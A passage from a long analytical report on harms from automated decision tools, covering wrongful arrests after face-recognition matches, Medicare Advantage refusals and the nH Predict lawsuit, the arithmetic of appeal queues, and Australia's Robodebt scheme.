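Richardson called the police to his home in Charlotte, North Carolina, about an unrelated disturbance. The officers found that he was wanted in Jacksonville, Florida, nearly 400 miles away, for selling a stolen car in a supermarket car park. Face recognition software had scored him as an 85% match, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom*. He was held for 33 days in North Carolina and 53 in Florida, according to Lancaster (2026) in *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, though Richardson put his time in Florida at about 50 days.

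Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026 after his lawyer sent them the timesheets. By then he had lost his job, and his wife said the family was homeless and the children were staying in different houses. They had lost their car and home because he lost his wages, and back pay alone would not undo that compounding harm.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that face recognition decided the case. In a statement to Action News Jax, it said the software only produced a possible suspect. The buyer and his brother had each spent about 30 minutes with the seller, and each then picked Richardson from a line-up on separate occasions. A judge later found enough evidence for the arrest.

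This is a better defence than Fargo's. Two witnesses who spent half an hour with someone are normally more reliable than one who glimpsed him. But if Richardson closely resembles the seller, both witnesses could make the same mistake, so the second identification adds much less than it seems to. The timesheets could have exposed the error, and asking his employer for them would have taken far less work than moving him between two states.

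#### Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020 two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. The Washington Post reports that a detective searched a database of mugshots using a blurry image of one attacker, whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. The software returned several names, including Gatlin's.

The guard had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. When officers showed him six photos in August 2021, he put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to another man. He then became unsure, and a detective encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. He picked Gatlin, and the detective said "Okay!" and told him to sign the photo.

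A body camera recorded all of this. A police report noted the recording, but the prosecutor learned of it only when an officer mentioned it in a deposition months after the arrest. A judge watched the video at a hearing in February 2024 and immediately excluded the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month because they had no other evidence.

Gatlin spent 16 months of that time in jail. He could not pay a $75,000 bond. He later got out under supervision but had to return after cutting off his ankle monitor. Some of the detention therefore resulted from his own action, but he would not have been wearing a monitor without the false match.

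The video discredited the case against Gatlin but didn't prove where he had been. He thinks he was at home with his family, but police first approached him eight months after the attack, and he had no evidence of what he did on an ordinary morning that long ago. Lipps and Richardson were luckier because a bank and an employer had records of their whereabouts. Someone without such records may lose the chance to prove his innocence before he knows he is a suspect.

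#### Robert Dillon

A man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, in November 2023. According to Dillon's complaint, a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office reported a "93% match" to Dillon on 15 December, and the investigating officer phoned him that afternoon. Dillon said he lived in Fort Myers, had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He then called both cities' police departments about the accusation, and staff at each told him it sounded like a hoax or scam.

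The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, although she later picked Dillon from a line-up. Licence-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. Then, according to the complaint, the investigation stopped for six months. On 31 July 2024 the officer applied for a warrant without mentioning the plate search, the phone call, or how far Dillon lived from a restaurant that the suspect often visited.

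These are one side's allegations, and no court has tested them yet. A car can also pass through a county without a camera recording it. But a man is unlikely to be a regular at a restaurant five hours from his home. The officer had seven months between the match and the warrant to consider this, but that time could help only if someone used it to check.

Dillon spent only one night in jail, but he had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to get out, and he lost income during the months of prosecution. Prosecutors dropped the case and the state erased the arrest record, but his mugshot stayed online and people still ask him about the accusation, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). A charge like this does much of its damage to a person's reputation immediately, so even release the next morning comes too late to prevent it.

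### Where the lawsuits stand

Lipps sued Fargo and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city has denied her allegations and asked a federal judge to dismiss the case permanently. That would bar her from bringing the claim again, though prosecutors can still refile the criminal charges.

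Dillon sued in June 2026. His amended complaint of 13 July dropped the sheriff whose office runs Florida's face-recognition database and names Jacksonville Beach, its investigating officer, the sergeant who reported the match, and the Jacksonville sheriff. Dillon is seeking damages and policy changes.

Gatlin sued the police in January 2025. In August 2026 his lawyers added Amazon Web Services to the suit, according to ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026). They blame its Rekognition software for the match and argue the software was a defective product. Amazon says its terms forbid police from using it for criminal investigations. If the claim succeeds, makers of face recognition software will have a reason to check how police use it, but a ruling may be years away.

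A decision in Kentucky gives the plaintiffs some encouragement. Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective in Florence who had him arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead and held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from paying damages.

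The ruling may be less useful where police also held a line-up. Jacksonville's sheriff can say that two witnesses corroborated the match with Richardson, and Dillon's lawyers will have to persuade the court that a witness who picks a lookalike adds very little evidence. Osorio must still prove his claims.

In three earlier cases, people received $200,000 to $300,000 in compensation, at least two of them more than four years after their arrest. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. He settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a promise that police would collect independent evidence before seeking a warrant. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey. He also got $300,000 in 2024, more than five years after his arrest, with no admission of wrongdoing. Randal Reid got $200,000 for nearly a week in jail, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful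 arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

These sums are far larger than the wages a person would lose in the same number of days, so compensation can be generous for the people who eventually get it. But a payment after four or five years comes much too late to cover the rent or keep a car. Williams and Parks received the same amount, although Parks spent about eight times as long in custody, so the sums are a poor measure of the harm done by each day in jail.

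### Why the known cases give no error rate

In January 2025, the Washington Post had found at least eight wrongful arrests after false face matches. By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15. Some of the newly reported arrests were old, so the higher count doesn't mean that such arrests became almost twice as common in those 17 months. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma arrested in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026.

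Dillon's complaint gives the month of arrest and the month of the first public report for 12 other people. The median gap is about nine and a half months. A count made in June 2026 would therefore miss many arrests from the previous year, even if all of them eventually became public.

The count also depends on what qualifies. The Post included Jason Vernau, whom the software correctly identified as the man in the bank's video, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer. The ACLU's list of states leaves out Kentucky, so it appears not to include Osorio. Payne (2026) has since reported another Jacksonville case in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. An innocent man, whom the article calls Nick, lost $45,000, and a court order required him to live apart from his daughter.

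Nobody knows how many people police have arrested after a face recognition match or what share of them were innocent, so we can't calculate an error rate. Most police departments don't have to report their use of face recognition, and in early 2025 only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose it.

If there have been 50,000 such arrests and the 15 known errors are the only ones, the error rate is 0.03%. If there have been 5,000 arrests and only one error in 20 has become public, it is 6%. The known cases are compatible with both rates, and laboratory tests don't settle the question. The software is almost perfect with clear photos, according to the Post, but no one has independently tested it under the conditions in which police use it, with blurry footage and an officer choosing from a list.

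The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Lipps, Richardson and Dillon all lived hundreds of miles from the crime, which is unusually easy to prove. A false match with someone who lives two streets away and was home alone would be much harder to disprove. The people on the list kept fighting until prosecutors dropped the charges, so the list would leave out an innocent person who pleaded guilty.

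The Post found that 15 of the 23 departments with detailed enough records had arrested people after a face recognition match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. The proportion may be different elsewhere, because these departments kept records and agreed to share them. These arrests were not necessarily mistakes, since the matches may have been correct.

Florence, the city where Osorio was arrested, was one of the 15. Its records showed four such arrests, and by January 2025 one of the four people had pleaded guilty to theft. That person may well have been guilty, but the plea would be hard to check. Harris County found its false pleas because a laboratory kept testing the stored drugs after defendants had pleaded guilty. To check a plea in a case that began with a face match, someone would have to find out where the person was on the day of the crime while the bank,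 employer or phone company still had the records.

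## Health insurance: refusals within a day, reversals after the patient has had to choose

American health insurers have to report how often they refuse care and how often they reverse a refusal on appeal, so researchers know far more about these decisions than about arrests after a face match. The best figures concern prior authorization, the requirement that an insurer agree to cover a treatment before the patient gets it. Insurers use it to avoid paying for care that does little good.

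Insurers use prior authorization heavily in Medicare Advantage, where private companies run health plans for members of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*, an advocacy group's account, explains that Medicare pays these companies a fixed monthly sum per member, however much care the member uses, so a company saves money when it refuses a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation, reports that 99% of members need prior authorization for some services.

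Prediction tools matter most when a patient leaves hospital and the insurer has to decide how much further care to cover. One such tool, nH Predict, estimates how much care the patient will need by comparing her with similar earlier patients. Staff can use the estimate to plan her discharge, or the insurer can treat it as a limit and refuse to pay for more. Such a refusal is an AI decision even when a doctor signs it. Software that only passes forms between the hospital and the insurer is simpler automation.

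### What a patient can do after a refusal

Suppose an 80-year-old woman has broken her hip. Her doctor wants to move her from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility for a few weeks of nursing and therapy, but her insurer refuses to pay. She can appeal and wait in the hospital, pay for the facility herself, or go home, perhaps with nurse visits that the insurer will cover.

HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* reports that extra days in hospital raise the risk of infections and falls. Many members also pay a daily charge while they are there, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). If she pays for the facility herself, the bill could be large, since traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for such a stay in 2023.

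Like the detained defendant, she can leave today if she accepts the decision but has to stay while she contests it. Her position is much milder, though, and losing the appeal would leave her no worse off than accepting the refusal, apart from the wait. If the stay is worth $16,000 to her and she has a 95% chance of winning, she should appeal as long as the waiting and effort cost her less than $15,200. At an invented $400 a day, six days in hospital would cost her $2,400, so she should appeal.

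Most people in her position don't appeal. Some may be content with a nurse's visits and value the stay at much less than $16,000. Others probably don't know that their chances are so good. The Medicare Rights Center says that some callers to its helpline don't know how to begin an appeal, and others can't wait for the outcome.

An insurer can also stop paying once the patient is in the facility. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) describes Mrs S, an 82-year-old in Connecticut with multiple sclerosis, who broke her leg falling out of her wheelchair. Her doctors thought she would need at least eight weeks of therapy before she could return to the apartment she shared with her husband. The first notice ending her coverage came after seven days. Her case may not have involved a prediction tool, but it shows how little time a patient may have before she must pay for each further day or leave.

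A patient who wins one appeal may have to appeal again during the same stay. Facilities have to send the insurer another two to four requests during an average stay, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* by LeadingAge, which represents providers of care to older people. If the insurer refused four requests, a patient with a 90% chance of winning each appeal would have a 66% chance of winning all four.

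### The inspector general's study of nursing admissions

The best evidence on these refusals comes from the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. It covers 19 insurers with about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members.

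The insurers refused 12% of the requests, with rates ranging from 0.4% at one company to 23% at another. Patients and their doctors or hospitals appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals they appealed. For every 1,000 requests, this amounts to 120 refusals, of which about 21 were reversed on appeal and about 98 were never appealed.

LeadingAge and the Medicare Rights Center both report that people who appealed waited an average of six days for a decision and that 17% waited ten days or more, so the other 83% waited about five days on average, or slightly less. A patient who wins still needs a facility with a free bed, so the full wait for care is longer.

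Six days is much shorter than the months or years that people wait in the criminal cases. But the patient needs the therapy now, and she has to decide tonight whether to stay or go home. If she goes home on day 2 and falls, a ruling in her favour on day 6 comes too late to prevent it.

Half of the requests went through naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. NaviHealth refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. LeadingAge blames naviHealth's algorithm for the many wrong decisions.

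The study doesn't support that conclusion, because it doesn't separate refusals that involved AI from those that didn't. The overturn rate across all insurers, including those that reviewed requests themselves, was 95%, so naviHealth's 97% is not unusual.

NaviHealth's refusal rates for other kinds of care are another reason for caution. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that it refused 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals, again more than other reviewers. But the company declared in a lawsuit over nH Predict that naviHealth doesn't use the tool for either kind of care. If that is true, naviHealth refuses requests unusually often even without nH Predict.

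Insurers refused 40% of nursing-home residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% for everyone else. LeadingAge reports that some insurers told the investigators these patients could go back to their nursing home and get occasional nursing or therapy there. Others doubted that people with severe cognitive problems could take part in daily therapy. Either reason could be right for a particular patient, but insurers can easily apply both to a whole group without looking closely at anyone in it.

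### How many of the refusals were wrong

Like any overturn rate, the 95% is not an error rate, but together with the appeal rate it sets limits on the share of refusals that were wrong. Let a be the appeal rate and v the overturn rate. If we count every reversal as an error and every refusal that survived an appeal as correct, then:

lowest possible share of wrong refusals = a × v = 0.18 × 0.95 = 17%

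highest possible share = a × v + (1 − a) = 17% + 82% = 99%

The lower limit on the share of refusals that were wrong assumes that every uncontested refusal was correct, and the upper limit assumes that every one was wrong. The true share is somewhere between the two, but we can't work out where from the appeals, because people who appeal are not typical. If the people who didn't appeal would have won half as often as those who did, about 56% of all refusals were wrong.

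KFF also gives the inspector general's figures for two more expensive kinds of care, and the same calculation works for them and for Medicare Advantage as a whole.

| Requests | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
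| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |

The 95% overturn rate can mislead. Insurers refused and then reversed about 21 of every 1,000 requests for skilled nursing, and about 84 of every 1,000 for long-term care hospitals. The long-term care figure was higher even though patients won a much smaller share of their appeals, because insurers refused a much larger share of requests.

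The lower limit may also be too high, because an insurer may reverse a refusal that was reasonable at the time. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Becker's that the inspector general had ignored the context of refusals, including missing documents. If a hospital forgets to send the therapist's notes and then includes them in the appeal, the first reviewer made no mistake given the documents in the file. If half of the reversals happened for this reason, the lower limit would fall from 17% to about 9%, though the patients would have waited just as long.

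Another explanation, from KFF, is that Medicare Advantage insurers may give in to the few people who appeal, even where they think the refusal was right, to protect their plans' public quality ratings. If an insurer stands by a refusal, an outside reviewer hears the case, and a ruling against the insurer can lower the plan's rating. This incentive can't be the whole explanation, because it also applies to inpatient rehabilitation, where insurers reversed only 43% of contested refusals. But giving in costs them less for skilled nursing (about $16,000 a stay) than for rehabilitation ($24,000) or a long-term care hospital ($43,000).

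UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its contested refusals of skilled nursing, according to Becker's. Missing paperwork is unlikely to explain nearly all of these reversals. When a company almost never defends its refusals, who gets care depends in practice on who has the strength to appeal.

To narrow the range between 17% and 99%, someone has to check refusals that nobody contested. A random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of wrong ones to within about five percentage points. LeadingAge reports that the inspector general plans to review a sample of case files on care after hospital, which could provide this estimate if the sample includes uncontested refusals. UnitedHealth's own audit won't help, because the company reviewed how it develops its medical policies, finding minor problems, but didn't examine how its staff apply them when they refuse care (Pifer Parduhn, 2026,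 *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*).

### Why other studies give different rates

In 2024 insurers refused 7.7% of all Medicare Advantage requests and fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that members contested. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 12% and an overturn rate of 67%. KFF counted different things in the two years, so these figures don't show that insurers became stricter or that patients' appeals got weaker.

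The 2024 figures cover every Medicare Advantage insurer and both ordinary and urgent requests. The 2025 figures come from six large insurers with 69% of the members, and the rates of 12% and 67% exclude urgent requests. Many requests to move someone out of hospital are probably urgent, so the 67% may exclude many of the appeals that patients are most likely to win.

KFF also weighted the 2025 figures by each insurer's membership rather than by its number of requests. This raises the refusal rate, because insurers that require approval for fewer services tend to refuse a larger share of requests. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and refused 12.8%, while Elevance received 3.0 and refused 4.2%. If the two had equal membership, weighting by members would give an average refusal rate of 8.5%, but they would have refused 6.4% of their combined requests.

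Weighting by membership probably lowers the overall overturn rate too. Kaiser Permanente reversed only 40% of appealed refusals in 2025. In 2024, it received 0.6 requests per member, and members appealed 1.6% of its refusals. It therefore decides very few appeals, but its 40% still counts in proportion to its membership.

The inspector general's 95% is higher than either of KFF's rates mainly because it covers only skilled nursing. KFF's figures combine services for which patients nearly always win their appeals with others for which they usually lose. An overturn rate for all services is therefore little help in deciding whether to appeal a particular refusal. Medicare's administrators are testing the collection of separate figures for each service this year and expect to require them from all plans in 2027.

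The 2025 data also include response times for the first time. The median was about one day for an ordinary request and just under ten hours for an urgent one. Appeals over skilled nursing took an average of six days in June 2024. This comparison is rough, because the 2025 figures are medians for all services and the 2024 figure is a mean for one service. The medians also don't show how long the slower half of decisions took, and insurers don't have to publish those times.

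### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, an elderly man in Wisconsin, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth later stopped paying for his care in a skilled nursing facility, and appeals on his behalf failed. McKnight's reports that his family and the family of another patient, Dale Tetzloff, each paid for months of further care until the men died in 2023. That November their estates sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota, and other patients later joined the suit.

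The plaintiffs allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide how much care to cover. According to FindLaw, they also allege that staff had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the tool predicted, and that the company disciplined or dismissed those who didn't.

The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and kept using it because only about 0.2% of members appeal. News reports have often repeated both numbers.

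According to BenefitsPRO (2023), the 90% is the share of refusals that federal administrative law judges reverse on appeal. These judges are the third stage of the process, so anyone who reaches them has already lost twice. Such people probably have much stronger cases than the average patient.

The 0.2% appeal rate comes from a KFF analysis of refusals in 2021, according to Healthcare Dive. It doesn't fit prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, where members appealed about 11% of refusals that year, and probably describes another kind of insurance or claim. Even if patients did appeal only 0.2% of the tool's refusals and won 90% of those appeals, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anything from about 0.2% to nearly 100%.

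UnitedHealth denies the central allegations. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, it said that its doctors make all coverage decisions according to Medicare's criteria, and that staff use the tool to suggest care and help families plan. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company also objects that one of the plaintiffs' statistics seems to cover the whole market, not just its own plans.

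The estimate matters if doctors would have decided differently without it, even if they signed every refusal. In a March 2026 order, the court cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. That fits the plaintiffs' account. But UnitedHealth started using them together, so the increase doesn't show which of them caused it. It also doesn't show how many of the extra refusals were wrong.

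#### Why the patients could sue before finishing their appeals

Medicare law normally requires patients to complete four stages of appeal before they go to court. An independent review organisation considers the refusal and then reconsiders it, then an administrative law judge and finally the Medicare Appeals Council review it. None of the plaintiffs had completed all four stages.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from completing the administrative appeals process before suing. One of his reasons was irreparable harm. Patients who lose coverage in the middle of treatment have to pay for it themselves or stop, and the complaint describes people who stopped, got worse and in some cases died. Paying the benefit later would not repair that. He contrasted this with an earlier case in which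 benefits had continued during the appeal and the court had found no such harm. The lack of interim protection therefore also gave patients a reason to go to court early.

The judge's other reason was that finishing the appeals looked futile. The plaintiffs allege that whenever a patient won, UnitedHealth soon issued another refusal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the last stage, so nobody received the final decision needed to sue. The judge had to assume at this stage of the case that the allegations were true, so he made no finding that the company did any of this. If it did, the overturn rate would be a very poor sign of whether appeals protect patients, because each reversal would count as a success even though the patient then faced another refusal.

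The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The two surviving claims concern the insurance contract. UnitedHealth told members in its documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care, and the court will have to decide whether the company kept that promise.

#### Where the case stands

Three years after the suit began, the two sides are still exchanging evidence. In the court's March *Order* (2026), a magistrate judge told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve, and how much the company expected to save on post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth. The company doesn't have to disclose nH Predict's source code or data, so the plaintiffs will find it harder to test whether the tool's estimates were accurate than to show how staff used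 them.

According to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), on 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence based on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator, and moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October. In its answer that month, UnitedHealth noted that the court had not yet allowed the case to proceed on behalf of all affected members. Under an earlier timetable, trial experts had until April 2027 to finish giving evidence, and the court has since postponed other deadlines.

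Even if the plaintiffs win, the damages might not pay for the care that patients missed. One of the plaintiffs' main measures of damages is the extra amount members paid for insurance because they believed doctors would make the decisions, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). This measure suits a class action, because every member paid premiums and a court could not easily work out what the missed weeks of therapy would have done for each person. As an alternative, the plaintiffs ask for compensation for the broken contracts themselves.

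The February 2025 ruling listed Carol Clemens, Frank Perry and William Hull as plaintiffs in their own names. By September 2026 their estates had replaced them. Only two of the eight remaining plaintiffs are patients suing for themselves.

### Faster approvals and the Medicare pilot

Insurers argue that automation mostly helps patients, because most requests are approved and the software speeds up those approvals. In June 2025 a group of insurers promised to approve more requests in real time by 2027. KFF thinks that AI and electronic forms probably explain part of the one-day median. But in a July 2025 poll, nearly a quarter of insured adults said their insurer had delayed their care in the past two years.

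The insurers' argument is good but limited. Out of 1,000 requests for skilled nursing, insurers approve 880. If software brought each approval forward by a day, patients would spend 880 fewer days in total waiting in hospital. The 22 patients who appeal a refusal wait about 130 days in total, so faster approvals could easily save more waiting than appeals cause. A quick refusal is also better than a slow one, because the patient can appeal sooner.

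But some patients save a day while others wait six. The 98 patients who are refused and never appeal add nothing to the total because they have no appeal pending. A company could therefore cut its average waiting time while wrongly refusing more people, if few of them appealed. The promise of real-time answers also covers only approvals. Some of the time that software saves could go to the staff who decide appeals.

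Traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly, has seldom required prior authorization. In 2024 it reviewed about 628,000 prior authorization requests, compared with nearly 53 million in Medicare Advantage. On 1 January 2026 it began testing AI and other technology for reviewing requests in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which runs in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The pilot covers services that the government considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse, including skin substitutes for severe wounds, some pain treatments, nerve stimulators and incontinence devices.

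KFF described the pilot four weeks after it began, too early for results on waiting times. The pilot's effect will differ between services. Waiting an extra two weeks for an incontinence device is unpleasant, but a severe wound may get worse in that time.

Earlier figures for traditional Medicare provide a rough baseline. Reviewers refused 22.9% of requests in 2024. In 2022, the latest year with comparable data on appeals, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of refusals and won 28.7% of those appeals. A similar overturn rate in the pilot wouldn't show that the AI is as accurate as the earlier reviewers. To find out, the government could have doctors recheck a random sample of refusals within a few days, while patients can still get the treatment.

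## How errors outrun review: human queues and mistakes repeated across thousands of people

Medicare Advantage insurers took an average of six days to decide appeals over skilled nursing, but patients appealed only 18% of the refusals. If they had appealed all of them, the same staff would have had five to six times as many appeals to decide.

The simplest formula for a queue shows how much this matters:

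average days to a ruling = 1 / (appeals the office can handle per day − appeals that arrive per day)

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests a day, patients appeal 12% of the refusals, and reviewers can handle 125 appeals a day. With 120 appeals arriving each day, the average time to a ruling is 1/(125 − 120), or a fifth of a day. If the appeal rate rises to 12.4%, the average becomes one day. At 13%, five more appeals arrive each day than reviewers can handle, so the backlog keeps growing.

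If everyone appealed, the backlog would grow by 875 cases a day. After 30 days it would reach 26,250 cases, which would take 210 days to clear even if no more appeals arrived. The office is fast only because 88% of the people who could appeal don't. If 30% of the refusals were wrong, the office couldn't keep up even if the only people who appealed were the 300 wrongly refused each day.

The formula gives a long-run average. It assumes that appeals arrive at random, that most are quick to decide while a few take much longer, and that nobody drops out. It also assumes that the office handles one case at a time. With many reviewers working in parallel, the true time would be somewhat longer because each file takes longer to review. The formula doesn't apply once arrivals reach capacity, because the average then has no limit.

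### What AI does to the queue

A chatbot can draft an appeal in minutes, so more people with good cases should contest decisions. The clearest signs of what might follow come from other kinds of paperwork. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The same increase at the insurer would bring 324 appeals a day and add almost 6,000 cases to the backlog in a month.

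The length of each appeal matters as well as the number. *Flow-by-Flow* multiplies the number of submissions by the time each takes and compares the result with the reviewers' available time. At the insurer, if appeals took 5% longer to read, capacity would fall from 125 to 119 a day, and the queue would start to grow even if the number of appeals stayed the same.

*Flow-by-Flow* also argues that hiring only postpones the problem when work grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by about 2.6 years. This is less worrying for appeals than for patents, because patients can appeal only after a refusal, while anyone can file another patent application. The insurer's appeals can't exceed 1,000 a day unless it refuses more requests or lets people appeal twice.

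An overloaded office may also keep its waiting times down by spending less time on each case. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners who got fewer hours per application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A hurried appeals officer might instead wrongly uphold a refusal, if that takes less explanation than reversing it.

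According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), American federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo argues that AI could help agencies process large numbers of claims and help courts and legislators check the results. If a tool let the insurer's reviewers decide 1,000 appeals a day as carefully as they now decide 125, keeping up would no longer depend on most people not appealing. But this is a proposal, and it would fail if the tool used for appeals had the same fault as the one used to refuse requests.

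### When one mistake happens thousands of times

A caseworker who misreads a rule can harm only the people whose files reach her desk, while a program with the same misunderstanding applies it to everyone until someone stops it:

people harmed = wrong decisions per day × (days to detect the fault + days to stop it)

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that one person's challenge can uncover an error that affects many others. This is one of the best arguments for appeals, but a slow queue weakens it. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly stops 50 people's benefits a day, 2% of them (one person a day) appeal, and each appeal takes 60 days. If managers notice a pattern only after the 30th successful appeal, on day 90, and take another 30 days to change the rule, it harms 50 × (90 + 30) = 6,000 people. Someone who read the appeals as they came in could see the pattern on day 30, which would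 halve the number to 3,000.

Four benefit systems show how differently the two delays can turn out.

| System | How it made decisions | People affected | Early warning | Stopped | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Data matching and averaging, not AI | About 433,000 | Tribunal rulings from 2016, with detailed reasons on 8 March 2017 | November 2019 | Most refunds in late 2020, further compensation from 2022 until at least 2028 |
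| MiDAS, Michigan | Fixed rules, not AI | About 40,000 | Federal lawsuit in April 2015 | August 2015 | Refunds by 2017, $20 million settlement in 2022 |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | An AI risk model, along with officials' own fraud investigations | Tens of thousands of families | Ombudsman's report in August 2017 | 2019 | Compensation under way since 2021 |
| Child Benefit, United Kingdom | Data matching followed by staff decisions, not AI | About 14,400 eligible claimants | Surge in phone calls in early October 2025 | End of October 2025 | Backdated payments, most by the end of December 2025 |

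### Robodebt and the 424 rulings

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. A man might have claimed benefits for six months while he had no income, then worked the other six months for A$2,000 a fortnight. His A$26,000 for the year would be averaged to A$1,000 a fortnight, as if he had earned that much while he was claiming. The government would then demand that he repay benefits he had been entitled to.

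The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. *Accountability and justice* reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

People who appealed against a Robodebt debt could win. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal began questioning income averaging in its rulings in 2016, and on 8 March 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney issued the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten says the commission found 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging, and that the government neither appealed these rulings nor changed its policy. Shorten was a minister attacking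 his political opponents, but the commission's own words support him. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes its finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". If the government had appealed to the tribunal's second tier, the cases would have become public.

The average debt was about A$4,000, so giving up all 424 debts in full would have cost the government about A$1.7 million, a thousandth of the total. Losing cost the government very little as long as each ruling applied to only one person. The tribunal had ruled correctly, but almost no one else with the same kind of debt heard about it.

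The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision. If the debts had been spread evenly from mid-2015 until then, about 265,000 of the 433,000 people would have received theirs after that decision. The scheme began as a small pilot, so the real number may be higher.

Most refunds came in late 2020, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. About A$112 million more followed in 2022, roughly what people could have earned in interest on the money they had paid back. In June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. People who choose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's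 *New robodebt class action settlement*. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than 11 years after Carney's first decision. As The New Daily reports, some people went without food because of the scheme, and some took their own lives.

The Royal Commission recommended that officials track tribunal rulings that raise important legal questions and report them to senior staff, according to a summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It also wanted the tribunal to publish such rulings. Both changes would help people learn that someone before them had won a similar case, though a government that wanted to keep its scheme could still ignore the rulings.

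### Michigan and the Netherlands

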